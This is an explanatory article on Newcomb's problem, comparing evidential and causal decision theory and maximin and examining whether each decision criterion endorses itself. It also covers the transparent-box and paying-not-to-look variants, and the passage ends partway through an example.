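# Whether rival decision criteria can each endorse themselves in Newcomb's problem

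## Newcomb's problem and the criteria that disagree about it

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how someone with given beliefs and aims ought to choose. A person must decide whether to take one box or two, after a reliable predictor has stocked the boxes according to what it expected that person to do. The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. According to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002), Nozick heard of it from a mutual friend at a cocktail party. Most people would readily accept both that you should maximize expected value and that you should take an option that is better whatever happens, but in Newcomb's problem these principles lead to different choices. After more than fifty years, philosophers still disagree about which to follow.

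A decision theory, or criterion, specifies which options a person may rationally choose in a decision problem, given their beliefs and values. People can also apply a criterion to the choice of which criterion to use. Part of the debate about Newcomb's problem is now about this choice, where each of the main rivals can endorse itself.

### The two boxes

You face two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You can take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). A predictor with an excellent record has already examined you and forecast your choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it expected you to take only that box, and left the box empty if it expected you to take both. Nozick added that it also left the box empty if it expected you to choose at random, for example by flipping a coin. You know these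 rules but not which forecast it made.

| | Predictor expected one-boxing (opaque box full) | Predictor expected two-boxing (opaque box empty) |
|---|---|---|
| **Take only the opaque box** | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| **Take both boxes** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The predictor has filled the boxes before you start to deliberate, so nothing you do now can change how much money is in the opaque box. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, states several conditions that other writers tend to leave implicit. The predictor is part of the physical world and cannot look directly into the future. You have ample time to think after it fills the boxes, because earlier thinking might have influenced its forecast. You care only about money, in proportion to the amount, and you play only once, so you have no reputation to build for a later round.

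Nozick remarked in 1969 that almost everyone finds the answer obvious, but that people divide about evenly over which answer that is. Gardner's 1974 *Scientific American* column, *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, printed Nozick's account of the first 148 letters that tried to resolve the puzzle. Readers favoured taking only the opaque box in 89 of these letters and taking both boxes in 37. In the other 22, they proposed some way of cheating or denied that the situation could arise. The count covers only readers who chose to write in, and it doesn't show which answer is right.

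### Expected value and dominance

A credence is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how confident you are that something is true. A utility is a number that measures how much you value an outcome. A decision problem consists of some options, a set of possible states of the world, exactly one of which is actual, and a utility for each option in each state. The expected value (or expected utility) of an option is the average of its utilities across the states, weighted by your credences.

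Pettigrew (2023), in *On choosing how to choose*, describes a patient who has one of two illnesses and can take one of two medicines. The first medicine has utility 9 if the patient has the first illness and 3 if the patient has the second. The second medicine has utilities 0 and 10 in those cases. A patient who is 40% confident of having the first illness gets an expected value of 0.4 × 9 + 0.6 × 3 = 5.4 from the first medicine and 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 10 = 6 from the second, so the patient should take the second.

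The expected value is simple to calculate in the medicine case because the choice of medicine does not affect which illness the patient already has. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes a student who reasons that, whether she is going to pass her exam or fail it, she will have more fun if she does not study, and concludes that she should not study. Her argument appeals to dominance, where one act dominates another if it does better in every state. The argument fails because dominance is a safe guide only when the states are independent of the acts, and studying changes her chance of passing. If she is 90% confident of passing when she studies and 20% confident when she does not, then on the textbook's utilities studying has an expected value of 0.1 and not studying has one of −0.6.

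However, the textbook traces the whole dispute to an ambiguity in the word "independence". States are probabilistically independent of your acts if learning what you do would not change your credence in them, and causally independent if your acts have no influence on them. The student's states are not independent in either sense. The states in Newcomb's problem are causally independent but not probabilistically independent, because your choice is excellent evidence about what the opaque box contains but has no effect on it.

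### The two formulas

Evidential decision theory (EDT) weights each state by your credence in it on the supposition that you perform the act. Write Cr(S | A) for your credence in state S given act A, and u(A, S) for the utility of doing A in S. The evidential value of an act is then

V(A) = Cr(S₁ | A) × u(A, S₁) + Cr(S₂ | A) × u(A, S₂) + …

with one term for every state. Causal decision theory (CDT) uses states K that your act cannot influence, and weights them by your credences as they stand, without supposing that you perform one act or the other:

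U(A) = Cr(K₁) × u(A, K₁) + Cr(K₂) × u(A, K₂) + …

Under each theory, you should pick an act with the highest value by that theory's formula. The letters V and U come from the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, they took V to measure how welcome the news of an act would be and U to measure how well the act serves your goals.

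CDT has several formulations. The one above is David Lewis's, from 1981. Gibbard and Harper, following a suggestion that Robert Stalnaker made in a letter to Lewis, instead used your credence in the conditional "if I were to do A, then S would obtain". In Newcomb's problem, the conditional "if I were to take both boxes, the opaque box would be full" is exactly as probable as the box being full, since taking both boxes would not empty it. The two versions therefore agree here, and so does a third by Brian Skyrms. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, writes a single formula for expected utility with a blank for the credence in each possibility relative to the act. Credence conditional on the act gives EDT, and a credence that tracks what the act would bring about gives CDT. The theories can therefore differ only in this credence while agreeing about every outcome and utility and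 about the aim of maximizing.

### A predictor that is right 99% of the time

Suppose the predictor forecasts correctly in 99% of cases, both for people who take one box and for people who take two, and let utility equal dollars. EDT gives

V(one-box) = 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000

V(two-box) = 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

and so favours one-boxing by $979,000. For CDT, let q be your credence that the opaque box is full. Then

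U(one-box) = q × 1,000,000

U(two-box) = q × 1,001,000 + (1 − q) × 1,000 = q × 1,000,000 + 1,000

Two-boxing comes out ahead by exactly $1,000 whatever q is. The predictor's accuracy does not appear in these two lines, though it may affect q. Someone who is sure they will take both boxes will also be fairly sure that the opaque box is empty, and may set q at 0.01. The values are then $10,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing. This person's expected value for two-boxing is no higher than it is under EDT, but they still judge that leaving the $1,000 behind would only make things worse.

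The size of EDT's margin depends on the accuracy, and its recommendation flips when the accuracy gets low enough. Call the accuracy R. EDT favours one box when

R × 1,000,000 > (1 − R) × 1,001,000 + R × 1,000

The right-hand side simplifies to 1,001,000 − R × 1,000,000, so the condition becomes R × 2,000,000 > 1,001,000, or R > 0.5005. The theories therefore disagree whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time, which is barely better than a coin toss. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two prizes. Neal notes that if the large prize were ten times the small one, EDT would recommend taking one box only if the predictor's accuracy were above 55%.

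Nozick presumed that everyone would take both boxes if the predictor's accuracy were 0.6, and he thought it crucial that the predictor be almost certain to be right. Neal thinks Nozick misjudged people. Many of Gardner's correspondents had calculated the expected values and said they would take one box at any accuracy of 0.5005 or higher. EDT also recommends one-boxing at 0.6, where it values one-boxing at $600,000 and two-boxing at $401,000. Anyone who accepts the evidential argument at 0.99 but rejects it at 0.6 must be relying on something besides expected value in dollars.

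The 99% figure describes the predictor's record with people in general, but EDT needs your credence about your own case. For the calculation to hold, Neal therefore requires that nothing else you know should shift that credence once you take your choice into account. He discusses a published story in which an oracle asks a contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. If she knows that nearly all such students take both boxes, she can work out before deciding that the opaque box is empty. Her choice then gives her no further evidence about the contents, so EDT, like CDT, recommends taking the $1,000 as well.

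### Whether dominance applies

CDT's verdict agrees with the dominance argument, which is that two-boxing pays $1,000 more whichever column of the payoff table is the true one. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* supports the point with an imaginary friend who has looked inside the opaque box and will signal which choice is better for you. She will signal that you should take both boxes whether the opaque box is empty or full. Since you already know what she would advise, it is hard to see why she would need to exist for you to follow her advice.

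One-boxers can answer that one row also beat the other in the exam student's table, and that she went wrong by relying on it because her probability of passing varied with what she did. The probability that the opaque box is full also varies with what you do. In his original essay, Nozick formulated the rule this reply suggests, that dominance applies only when the states are probabilistically independent of the acts. He then rejected it because of cases like the following, which he retold in Gardner's column.

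A man knows that his father was one of two people, only one of whom carried a dominant gene for a disease that kills in the mid-thirties. The gene also disposes carriers to scholarly pursuits. The man would be somewhat happier as an academic than as a baseball player, whether or not he has the gene, but choosing the academic life would be evidence that he has it. Under the probabilistic rule, he cannot appeal to dominance, and if his fear of the disease is strong enough, he should choose baseball. Nozick called this reasoning "perfectly wild", since no choice of career can change who the man's father was. He concluded that dominance fails only where acts influence states. In a note to the 1969 essay, he conceded a weakness in the example. The man already knows that he prefers scholarship, and this preference is presumably as good a sign of the gene as choosing scholarship would be.

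Nozick also did not think that a parallel case could settle the matter alone. He wrote that anyone who offers one must also explain why Newcomb's problem seems so much harder. He made the same demand of one-boxers, including a reader who held that the problem has the same structure as a case in which you choose first and in the open. If that were right, one-boxing would be plainly correct. But in the open case your choice causes the box to be filled, and the dispute is about whether it matters that Newcomb's problem lacks that causal link.

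Another attempt to avoid the dominance argument redefines the states as "the predictor is right" and "the predictor is wrong". One-boxing then pays $1,000,000 if the predictor is right and nothing if it is wrong, while two-boxing pays $1,000 if it is right and $1,001,000 if it is wrong, so neither act dominates the other. A two-boxer will reply that these states are not causally independent of the act, because the prediction has already been made and your choice determines whether it is right.

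The security criterion, or maximin, selects the act with the best worst-case outcome, which requires no credences. The worst case is $1,000 for two-boxing and $0 for one-boxing, so maximin recommends two-boxing.

### Which act, and which criterion

EDT recommends taking one box, while CDT and maximin recommend taking two. Which criterion each of them recommends is a separate question. Skyrms observed in 1982, in a passage that Meacham quotes, that choosing a method for making decisions is itself a decision problem, to which a sufficiently general method will apply. *Choosing How to Choose* (Pettigrew, Campbell-Moore and Konek, 2025) refers to the "higher-level advice" that a decision theory gives in addition to its advice about particular choices.

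To get that advice, you draw up a new table whose options are criteria, such as EDT, CDT and maximin. Each state specifies which decision problem you will face, what the world will be like when you face it, and which act you would pick if a criterion permits several. The utility of a criterion in a state is the utility of the act it would lead you to perform there. You then apply one of the criteria to this table as you would to any other. Pettigrew calls a criterion self-recommending if it is among the options it permits, and self-undermining if it is not. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) calls a theory that is not self-recommending "unstable under reflection".

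Meacham defines self-recommendation relative to a perspective, meaning a set of credences and utilities. A rule is self-recommending from a perspective when the overall strategy of someone who follows it is among the strategies that the rule ranks best. A criterion may therefore endorse itself for one person but not for another who expects to meet different problems. Self-endorsement also depends on what the choice of criterion can still affect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows that a causal decision theorist who prepares for Newcomb's problem in advance may rationally cultivate a disposition to one-box, though it holds that one-boxing itself remains irrational. Policy-level criteria, which assess a whole plan of responses at once, usually adopt that earlier standpoint.

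The expected values computed above do not answer the higher-order question because, as Sjölander (2026) points out in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, both formulas score acts without referring to the theories that select them. To compare theories, he proposes measuring the average utility that would result if a whole population adopted each one, which is similar to asking whose followers end up richer. The test of self-recommendation has no such independent measure, since the criterion being tested is also used to do the ranking. A theory can also pass this test trivially. Pettigrew gives the example of a theory that permits every available option, which is self-recommending because it never rules anything out, but is plainly not correct.

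## Why each criterion recommends itself once the prediction is made

Suppose the predictor has already filled the boxes. Before you choose, you must adopt EDT, CDT or maximin, and you will then do what it recommends. Adopting a criterion costs nothing, and you know the predictor is right 99% of the time.

You know which decision problem you face, and each of the three criteria permits exactly one act, so you are uncertain only about whether the opaque box is full. Adopting EDT leads you to take one box, and adopting CDT or maximin leads you to take both. The outcomes are therefore those of the original payoff table, with the two-boxing row repeated.

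This set-up assumes that you can still change your mind after the predictor has examined you. Neal makes the same assumption about Newcomb's problem itself, where participants may have thought about the boxes beforehand but are free to reconsider. He contrasts this with Spohn's 2011 view that thinking about the question only brings out an opinion you already held, so that you had in effect decided before the prediction. If Spohn is right, adopting a criterion after the prediction would presumably also mean finding out which one you already held. Neal objects that people do reconsider their views and reach quite different conclusions.

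### How the criteria score one another

Each row of the following table uses one criterion to score all three options.

| Scored by | Adopt EDT (take one box) | Adopt CDT (take both) | Adopt maximin (take both) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **EDT** (expected value given the adoption) | $990,000 | $11,000 | $11,000 |
| **CDT** (expected value with credence q that the box is full) | q × $1,000,000 | q × $1,000,000 + $1,000 | q × $1,000,000 + $1,000 |
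| **Maximin** (worst outcome) | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The scores in the first row are the EDT values calculated earlier for the two acts, now conditional on your adopting each criterion. Maximin scores the same as CDT because it leads to the same act. Under EDT, adopting either rival is therefore $979,000 worse than adopting EDT.

The second row uses the same q throughout, because nothing you adopt now can change what is in the box. The two criteria that recommend two-boxing therefore score $1,000 higher than EDT whatever q is. Someone who fully expects to follow EDT might set q at 0.99. CDT would then score adopting EDT at $990,000 and adopting CDT or maximin at $991,000, so it would still favor switching.

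In the third row, the worst case is an empty box. EDT therefore ranks itself first, while CDT and maximin each rank CDT and maximin joint first. All three criteria recommend themselves, since a tie for first place is enough.

Pettigrew gave the general method for making a table like this, but the scores here are calculated from the definitions of the three criteria, not taken from a published result. His theorem about expected utility covers only problems whose states are independent of the acts, and he left the evidential and causal theories for future work.

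EDT's row assumes that adopting EDT is exactly as good a sign of a full box as taking one box. This is reasonable if, once your act is known, how you arrived at it is no further evidence about the prediction. Neal's condition ensures this by requiring that, given your act, nothing else you know should shift your credence that the predictor is right. The condition covers facts about how your deliberation is going, such as that you have just recalled Nozick's arguments for taking both boxes, and it would also cover the fact that you have adopted a particular criterion.

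Sjölander makes a similar assumption when he compares theories that lead to the same act. He allows that followers of one two-boxing theory might be more "opaque" to the predictor than followers of another, but sets this possibility aside. Without some such assumption, the tie in EDT's row could disappear. If the predictor were right about 99% of people who follow CDT but only 90% of people who follow maximin, EDT would score adopting maximin at 0.10 × 1,001,000 + 0.90 × 1,000 = $101,000. EDT would still rank itself first, but it would rank maximin above CDT.

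### Why the result is nearly automatic

The pattern in the table depends little on the details of Newcomb's problem. Let F be any criterion that scores each act and permits the acts with the highest score. For any criterion G, let act(G) be the act you would perform if you adopted G. The argument has three steps.

1. F permits only acts with the highest score, so by F's scoring, act(F) does at least as well as act(G), whatever G is.
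2. Adopting a criterion matters only through the act it yields, so F gives adopting G the same score as act(G), and gives adopting F the same score as act(F).
3. By F's scoring, then, adopting F does at least as well as adopting G, and F is among the criteria that F permits.

The first step is the definition of F, and the third follows from the other two. Only the second is substantive, and what it requires depends on the criterion. For EDT, it requires that learning which criterion you adopted would tell you no more about the state of the world than learning which act you will perform. For CDT, it requires that adopting a criterion has no effects you care about except those of the act. For maximin, it requires that adopting a criterion and performing its act have the same possible outcomes.

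Pettigrew and colleagues make a closely related point. They remark that if you are certain which decision problem you will face, a decision theory will count itself as permissible and anything that disagrees with it as impermissible. They are discussing theories of risk, in a setting where states are independent of acts. Applying their remark to EDT and CDT in Newcomb's problem is a further step, which relies on the second premise of the argument above.

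The argument also explains the ties. If two criteria yield the same act, the second step gives them the same score under every criterion. CDT and maximin therefore tie in Newcomb's problem, though other problems can separate them. In the medicine problem described earlier, CDT selects the second medicine, which has the higher expected value, and maximin selects the first, which has the better worst case.

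Suppose you knew you were about to face the medicine problem. By CDT's scoring, CDT would get 6 and maximin 5.4. By maximin's scoring, maximin would get 3 and CDT 0. EDT would now tie with CDT, because choosing a medicine is no evidence about which illness the patient has. The criteria that agree with each other are different from those in Newcomb's problem, but each criterion still comes out best, or joint best, by its own scoring.

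### Why passing proves little

Pettigrew notes that a theory permitting every option passes the test trivially. He concludes that a criterion which rules out very little will not rule itself out, so he finds it more impressive when a strict criterion passes. However, strict criteria also pass automatically when you know which problem you face and adopting a criterion matters only through the act it leads you to choose.

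Even a criterion that nobody would defend can rank itself above its rivals. Suppose a perverse criterion selects the act with the lowest evidential expected value. In Newcomb's problem it selects two-boxing, at $11,000, over one-boxing, at $990,000. Applied to the choice of criterion, it again selects the option with the lowest value. Adopting the perverse criterion is worth $11,000 and adopting EDT is worth $990,000, so the perverse criterion ranks itself above EDT. It would also select $10 over $20, and it would then endorse itself because following it leads to the smaller amount.

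The test also gives neither side a new reason. CDT ranks itself $1,000 above EDT because it holds q fixed, which is also why it ranked two-boxing $1,000 above one-boxing. A one-boxer who doubts that you should hold q fixed when choosing boxes will doubt it equally when choosing criteria. Likewise, the $979,000 in EDT's row will not persuade a two-boxer who thinks that good news about the box is no reason to act.

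Asking which criterion you should use to choose a criterion doesn't help either. At this third level, using EDT leads you to adopt EDT and then take one box, a sequence worth $990,000 by EDT's measure. Using CDT leads you to adopt a two-boxing criterion, which is worth $1,000 more than the alternative by CDT's measure. The same table applies at every higher level, as long as each choice matters only through the final act.

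Failing the test might still count against a criterion, even though passing it counts for little. Pettigrew uses the test to eliminate theories, not to confirm them. It can eliminate a theory only when one of the assumptions behind the automatic result is false.

### When the automatic result can fail

The second step of the argument is false if your payoff depends on which theory you adopt and not only on how you act. For example, if a benefactor paid $5,000 to anyone who adopted EDT, CDT would rank EDT above itself, because the payment is larger than the $1,000 that a one-boxer leaves behind. This violates an assumption that Sjölander states formally, that changing your decision theory must not change your utility if your act stays the same.

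He points out that Newcomb's problem itself violates the assumption if people's decision theories influence the prediction. This could happen if the predictor picks up on things that a person's theory affects, such as eye movements or neural activity. Let Δ be the amount by which the probability of a two-boxing prediction would rise if everyone followed CDT instead of EDT. If people's beliefs are correct and the predictor is accurate enough for EDT to recommend one-boxing, CDT does better on his measure of average utility exactly when

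Δ < small prize ÷ large prize

With the usual prizes, the right-hand side is 0.001, so CDT loses its lead once the switch raises that probability by more than a tenth of a percentage point. If an agent adopts a criterion after the predictor has filled the boxes, the adoption comes too late to influence the prediction, so Δ is zero and CDT wins by $1,000. Adopting a criterion beforehand may influence the prediction, and Pettigrew and colleagues note that causal decision theorists would in that case pay for a pill that turned them into one-boxers.

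EDT can fail to endorse itself even when adopting a criterion can't affect the prediction, because a correlation between the two is enough. Suppose the predictor is right about 99% of people who follow EDT but 99.9% of people who follow a flat rule of always taking one box. Under EDT, the expected payoff is $999,000 for adopting the flat rule and $990,000 for adopting EDT, although both lead to the same act and the contents of the boxes are already fixed. This example drops the assumption that, given your act, how you arrived at it reveals nothing more about the prediction.

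Another difficulty arises when you learn something after adopting a criterion but before acting. You evaluate the criterion with your current credences, but it will select an act using your later ones, and the act that looks best then may belong to a plan that looks poor now. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) describes a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent and the predictor has put in the million if and only if it predicted that you would take one box on seeing the million. Someone who follows EDT takes both boxes after seeing the contents, whatever they are. Before looking, however, EDT ranks a rule of always taking one box above itself, as Meacham shows for a similar case.

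Meacham also lists some ways the passage of time can stop a criterion from endorsing itself without discrediting it. Someone who knows that a coin landed heads, and that she will forget this before she can bet, may do better by planning always to bet on heads than by following EDT. Someone who cares about others' happiness now but expects to care only about money later will not want her future choices to serve her future values.

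Meacham's remaining case is a drinker who enjoys the atmosphere of the local bar but expects to give in to temptation there. EDT tells her to stay at home, yet it scores the strategy of going to the bar and not drinking higher, because it scores a strategy assuming she sticks to it. To exclude such cases, Meacham considers only people who expect to update their credences by conditionalization (the standard rule for revising credences on new evidence), keep the same utilities, and almost never depart from the criterion. Someone who adopts a criterion in front of the filled boxes and immediately acts on it meets these requirements by stipulation.

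The automatic result also assumed that you know which problem you will face. If you don't, a criterion that selects the best act in each possible problem may not be the best overall. This doesn't happen with expected value when the states are independent of both your acts and the problem you face. A criterion's overall score is then the sum of its scores in the possible problems, each weighted by your credence that you will face it, so a criterion that does best in every problem also does best overall.

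Scores do not add up in this way for risk-sensitive theories, where the importance of one possible outcome depends on what else might happen. Pettigrew and colleagues describe an investor who, if offered the choice, prefers a 10/11 chance of £5 million to a certain £1 million. But if there were only an 11% chance of getting the offer, and she would otherwise receive £1 million anyway, she would instruct her stockbroker to take the certain million. That instruction guarantees her £1 million, while an instruction to take the risk would introduce a 1% chance of ending up with nothing. Her criterion therefore recommends a strategy that conflicts with its own advice about the choice. Scores that don't add up can produce such conflicts but don't always, since Pettigrew proves that maximin still recommends itself in a setting where the future problem is unknown.

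Finally, the argument assumed that F scores the acts in the same way when you choose a criterion as when you act. CDT's scores can change between the two, because they depend on your credences about the state of the world, and learning what you are going to choose can give you evidence about that state. In Newcomb's problem this doesn't affect CDT's recommendation, because CDT favours two-boxing by $1,000 at every value of q.

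CDT can fail to recommend itself in cases of decision instability, which Meacham defines as cases where, given that you perform any one of the available acts, some other act has a higher expected value. In Gibbard and Harper's case Death in Damascus, a man must go to Damascus or Aleppo, knowing that Death has probably predicted his choice and will be waiting there. Whichever city he expects to visit, CDT favours the other. If he realizes that following CDT will take him to Aleppo, CDT recommends adopting a criterion that sends him to Damascus instead. Once he is confident that he will adopt that criterion, CDT no longer recommends it. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (Khan 2023) studies unstable problems like this one by extending a theory of deliberation that Huttegger developed to reconcile the evidential and causal prescriptions.

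## The evidential view and where it stops endorsing itself

Evidentialists treat your own choice as one of the facts you can learn from. In *Evidential Decision Theory*, Ahmed (2021) sums up evidential decision theory (EDT) as "Do what you most want to learn that you will do", and he calls the quantity V the "news value" of an act. EDT counts good news in the same way whether the act causes something good or is a sign of something good that is already there. Richard Jeffrey, who formulated the theory in *The Logic of Decision* (1965), held that there is no real difference between preferring something as an act and preferring it as news, because "you make the news" (quoted in Gallow 2020, *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News*).

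### The case for counting your act as evidence

In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) reject EDT but explain its appeal. To work out how well off you would be after taking both boxes, you should consider only the possibilities in which you take both. When the predictor is 99% accurate, the opaque box is empty in nearly all of them. CDT instead uses your overall credence that the box is full, which also reflects the possibilities in which you take one box. Someone who is fairly sure of taking one box might set that credence at 0.9. CDT then values two-boxing at $901,000, although this person believes that people who take both boxes nearly always leave with $1,000. An evidentialist would therefore reject $901,000 as the figure to use in deciding whether to take both.

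Ahmed also connects EDT to the view that your decision-making is as open to outside influence as your digestion. Most people expect a theory of choice to mention the effects of what you do, and he thinks this expectation goes with a picture of the chooser as someone who can intervene in the world without being subject to it. If a predictor can work out your choice from the state of your brain, your choice is a symptom of that state, and an evidentialist sees no reason to ignore a symptom because it is your own act.

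Evidentialists add that one-boxers foreseeably end up richer. Ahmed and Price (2011), in *Arntzenius on "Why ain'cha rich?"*, call this the best-known argument for evidential decision theory. However, Bales (2018), in *Richness and rationality*, lists both Terry Horgan, who published a defence of one-boxing in 1981, and the two-boxer David Lewis among those who think this argument leaves the dispute unresolved.

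The same reasoning applies to choosing a criterion once the boxes are filled. If you learn that you have adopted EDT, you learn that you will take one box, so the million is probably there. If you learn that you have adopted CDT, you learn that you will take both, so the opaque box is probably empty. An evidentialist judges any act only by whether she would be glad to learn that she had done it, and she would be glad to learn that she had adopted EDT. She doesn't have to believe that adopting it changes what is in the boxes.

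Lewis objected in 1981 that EDT recommends managing the news one receives instead of improving one's situation. In his view, it "commends the ostrich as rational". Gallow illustrates the complaint with a game show in which a contestant can take or leave a guaranteed $10,000. The producers have put $1,000,000 behind another door if their software, which is 51% reliable, predicted that the contestant would leave the $10,000. Under EDT, leaving the $10,000 is worth $510,000 and taking both prizes is worth $500,000, even though leaving it doesn't improve what is behind the other door.

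A committed one-boxer will accept that verdict too. Isaacs and Levinstein therefore think Newcomb's problem cannot establish Lewis's charge. Other theories, such as functional decision theory, recommend one-boxing without giving any weight to good news. Functional decision theory considers what would follow if your decision procedure had a different output wherever it runs, including inside the predictor. To test EDT's treatment of news, critics need cases where one-boxers find its advice harder to accept.

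### When you can see the money

In the version with two transparent boxes, the predictor put the million in the large box if and only if it expected you to take only that box after seeing it full. Suppose the predictor is right about 99% of people and has already filled the large box or left it empty, but you have not looked yet.

An EDT agent who looks inside the box before choosing will take both boxes whatever she sees, because her act is no longer evidence about the contents. If she sees the million, her credence that the box is full is 1 conditional on either act, so one-boxing is worth $1,000,000 and two-boxing $1,001,000. If she sees an empty box, the values are $0 and $1,000.

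Before looking, she can compare keeping EDT with adopting a rule of taking one box whatever she sees:

V(one-box rule) = 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000

V(keep EDT) = 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

A slightly better rule, worth $990,010, takes one box on seeing the million and both on seeing an empty box. When the box was opaque, EDT also valued one-boxing at $990,000 and two-boxing at $11,000, and it ranked itself first because it led to one-boxing. Here it leads to two-boxing, so by its own scoring it is $979,000 worse than always taking one box. The prediction is already made, and no rule she adopts can change it.

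CDT does not have this problem. Let q be your credence, before looking, that the large box is full. As with the opaque box, CDT ranks itself $1,000 above the one-box rule whatever q is. It ranks itself above the slightly better rule by q × $1,000, which is never negative. Looking moves q to 1 or 0, but CDT recommends two-boxing at every value of q, so its recommendation does not change.

The near-automatic argument for self-endorsement assumed that you learn nothing between adopting a criterion and acting on it, but with transparent boxes you do. The failure isn't due to a defect in the agent. She expects to update by conditionalization, keep the same aims and follow EDT throughout, as Meacham's version of the test requires. Wells (2019), in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, makes this point about a closely related case. He allows for exceptions like those Meacham lists, and for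 people who face an infinite series of decisions, but none of these covers the EDT agent, so he calls the failure anomalous.

### Paying not to look

In Wells's case the large box is opaque again, and the predictor has forecast only how many boxes the agent will take. She may look inside before choosing, or pay a fee to choose without looking. An EDT agent knows that if she looks, she will take both boxes whatever she sees. Looking is therefore a sign that the predictor expected her to take both and left the large box empty. If she doesn't look, she will take only the large box, which is a sign that it is full.

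If the predictor is 90% accurate, an evidential decision theorist values choosing without looking at $900,000 and looking at $101,000, so she would pay up to $799,000 to avoid seeing what is in the box. At 99% accuracy, the figure rises to $979,000. A causal decision theorist looks, since looking is free, and then takes both boxes.

Paying the fee makes sense to an EDT agent only because this predictor forecasts what people actually do. In the transparent version, the predictor forecasts what she would do if she saw the million. Shutting her eyes would not help her there, because she would still take both boxes if she saw it.

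Paying to avoid information goes against a result that the statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967, that free information never lowers the expected utility of a decision. Wells gives an ordinary example in *Evidence and Rationalization*. You are 75% confident that $100 is in box A and otherwise think it is in box B. Taking A without looking is worth $75, but looking in A first is worth $100, since you will then know which box to take. In general, looking first lets you choose the best act for each thing you might learn, and on average this does at least as well as choosing any single act in advance.

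Schwarz explains in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* that Good's proof fails under EDT because it gives each possible observation the same probability whether or not the agent looks. For an EDT agent, an empty box is improbable if she takes one box without looking and very probable if she looks. Suppose she is convinced that she will take one box without looking, so her credence that the box is full is close to 1. Good's formula would then value looking at nearly $1,001,000, even though she believes she would probably find the box empty if she looked.

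Evidentialists can point out that following CDT also sometimes means refusing free information, as Patrick Maher showed in 1990. In an example of Schwarz's, a psychologist has put $1 in whichever of two boxes she thinks you would take if you had no evidence favouring either. Someone who saw her do it hands you a note naming the box, and you are 90% confident that the note is true. According to CDT, you should leave the note unread, because you can then expect to get the dollar, whereas if you read it you will follow it and have only a 90% chance.

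Refusing information can make sense even without a predictor. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, imagine an unmarked clock with one hand that points to one of 60 positions. A glance narrows the position down only to the true one and its two neighbours. If the hand is at 53, you will think it is at 52, 53 or 54, and since two of these are even, you will be two-thirds confident that the number is even. Looking therefore always makes you favour the wrong answer. Suppose a bet on odd or even costs 60 cents and pays $1 if it wins. You will buy the losing bet if you look and neither bet if you don't. You know this beforehand, so you should not look.

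Ahmed and Salow replace Good's advice with a weaker principle, that you should make your act depend on the answer to a question whenever you can do so freely. Looking is worthwhile when it achieves this. The principle fits the EDT agent's behaviour quite well. Looking does not make her act depend on the contents of the box, because she takes both boxes whatever she sees. If a machine could carry out the rule worth $990,010 in the transparent version, she would use it.

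Isaacs and Levinstein also don't base their argument on her refusal to look. They discuss a version in which she pays $1 not to find out what is in the box. She would prefer to commit her later self to taking one box, but she can't. Paying the dollar at least stops her from later making a choice she now expects to be bad.

### Whether new evidence excuses the change

The usual defence of EDT in these cases is that new evidence can legitimately change which act is rational. Before you look, a plan to take one box is the best news available. Once you have seen the boxes, you know their contents, and the only open question is whether to leave $1,000 behind. Schwarz reports in *Why ain'cha rich?* that Ahmed gives this defence in his 2014 book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*. Ahmed argues that what is foreseeable depends on the agent's evidence when choosing. If you can see that there is no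 million, then getting one is not a foreseeable outcome of anything you do, so EDT has not recommended a foreseeably worse act.

Schwarz accepts the point under that sense of "foreseeable" but asks why we should use that sense to evaluate a decision rule. If you judge a rule by its expected payoff at the moment of choice, using probabilities conditional on the act, you are already judging it by EDT.

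Some philosophers go further and hold that only a person at a moment can be rational or irrational, not a person over time. Ahmed and Salow describe this view without endorsing it. They compare the case to the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two people can each choose rationally and still end up worse off than if both had cooperated. The EDT agent's earlier and later selves may be in a similar position. Each self does what is best by her own evidence, and on this view there is no additional person, extended over time, who could be irrational.

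These replies may justify each of her acts, but they do not make EDT self-recommending. Before looking, she knows she will receive new evidence and has already allowed for everything it might be. EDT still recommends that she adopt a rule of ignoring what EDT will recommend later. An evidentialist who is content with this must accept that a correct criterion need not recommend itself, and can no longer object to CDT for undermining itself.

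Another defence is that the EDT agent does badly only because she can't bind herself. Wells attributes to Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2004) the principle that a theory's odd consequences don't count against it if they arise only for people who can't bind themselves. Wells rejects this principle. People who can bind themselves have different options, so they face a different decision problem, and good advice in one problem doesn't excuse bad advice in another. He would accept the excuse only if no theory could avoid the odd consequence without binding, but a CDT agent avoids paying the fee without binding herself. The defence also implies that EDT fails to endorse itself here, since the EDT agent would bind herself to disobey EDT.

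The appeal to new evidence is more convincing when you don't know beforehand what the evidence will give you reason to do. Someone who orders a medical test usually doesn't know this, but the EDT agent knows she will have reason to take both boxes whatever she sees. In *Evidence and Rationalization*, Wells finds EDT's advice here odd but "at least self-reinforcing", because EDT also recommends not looking. He then describes a case in which EDT permits looking.

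Sue may take box A or box B, one of which contains $100. A predictor has forecast her choice and tossed a fair coin to decide where to put the money, so whichever box she takes has an even chance of containing it. The predictor also set a red switch and a green switch according to further coin tosses, and Sue may look at one of them before choosing. If the predictor expected her to take A, there are four equally likely arrangements. In one, the red switch is on and the money is in A. In the other three, the red switch is off, and the money is in A once and in B twice. If the predictor expected her to take B, the red switch is on in three arrangements, and the money is in A in one of these and in B in two. In the remaining arrangement, the red switch is off and the money is in A.

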